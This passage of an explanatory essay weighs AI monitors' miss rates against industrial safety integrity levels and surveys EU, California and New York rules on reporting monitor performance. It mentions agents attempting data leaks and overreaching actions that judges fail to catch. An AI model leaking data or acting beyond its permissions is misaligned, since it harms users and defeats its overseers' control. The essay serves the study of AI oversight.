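A judge that misses 5.7% of attempted leaks falls numerically within SIL 1, while one that misses 17% of overreaching actions meets no level. But these bands are for equipment that has to act at most once a year. For more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and the judge misses 5.7 leaks per million actions, a leak gets through about every 18 hours, which is roughly 5,700 times the SIL 1 limit.

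A developer could not claim SIL 1 from a low miss rate alone, because the standard also sets requirements for design, quality control and verification. Feakins and colleagues suggest that similar levels could be useful for frontier AI, though they note long-standing reservations about SILs. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would borrow another part of the standard, the safety manual that comes with a component and lists the conditions under which its safety claim holds. Model providers could supply such a manual now, before anyone agrees on failure bands.

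### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not require developers to state a monitor's error rate. According to the law firm BCLP, developers who sign the Code must give regulators a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, describing how they identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code also expects developers to keep assessing whether their mitigations work, but it accepts qualitative estimates of risk.

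The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information and recall models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission could therefore ask for a monitor's test results, even though the Code does not prescribe a format for them.

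California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but neither law sets a maximum miss rate for monitors or requires developers to state one. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who writes that a monitor "prevents" such a risk, despite having test results that show misses, could therefore have a legal problem as well as a weak safety case.
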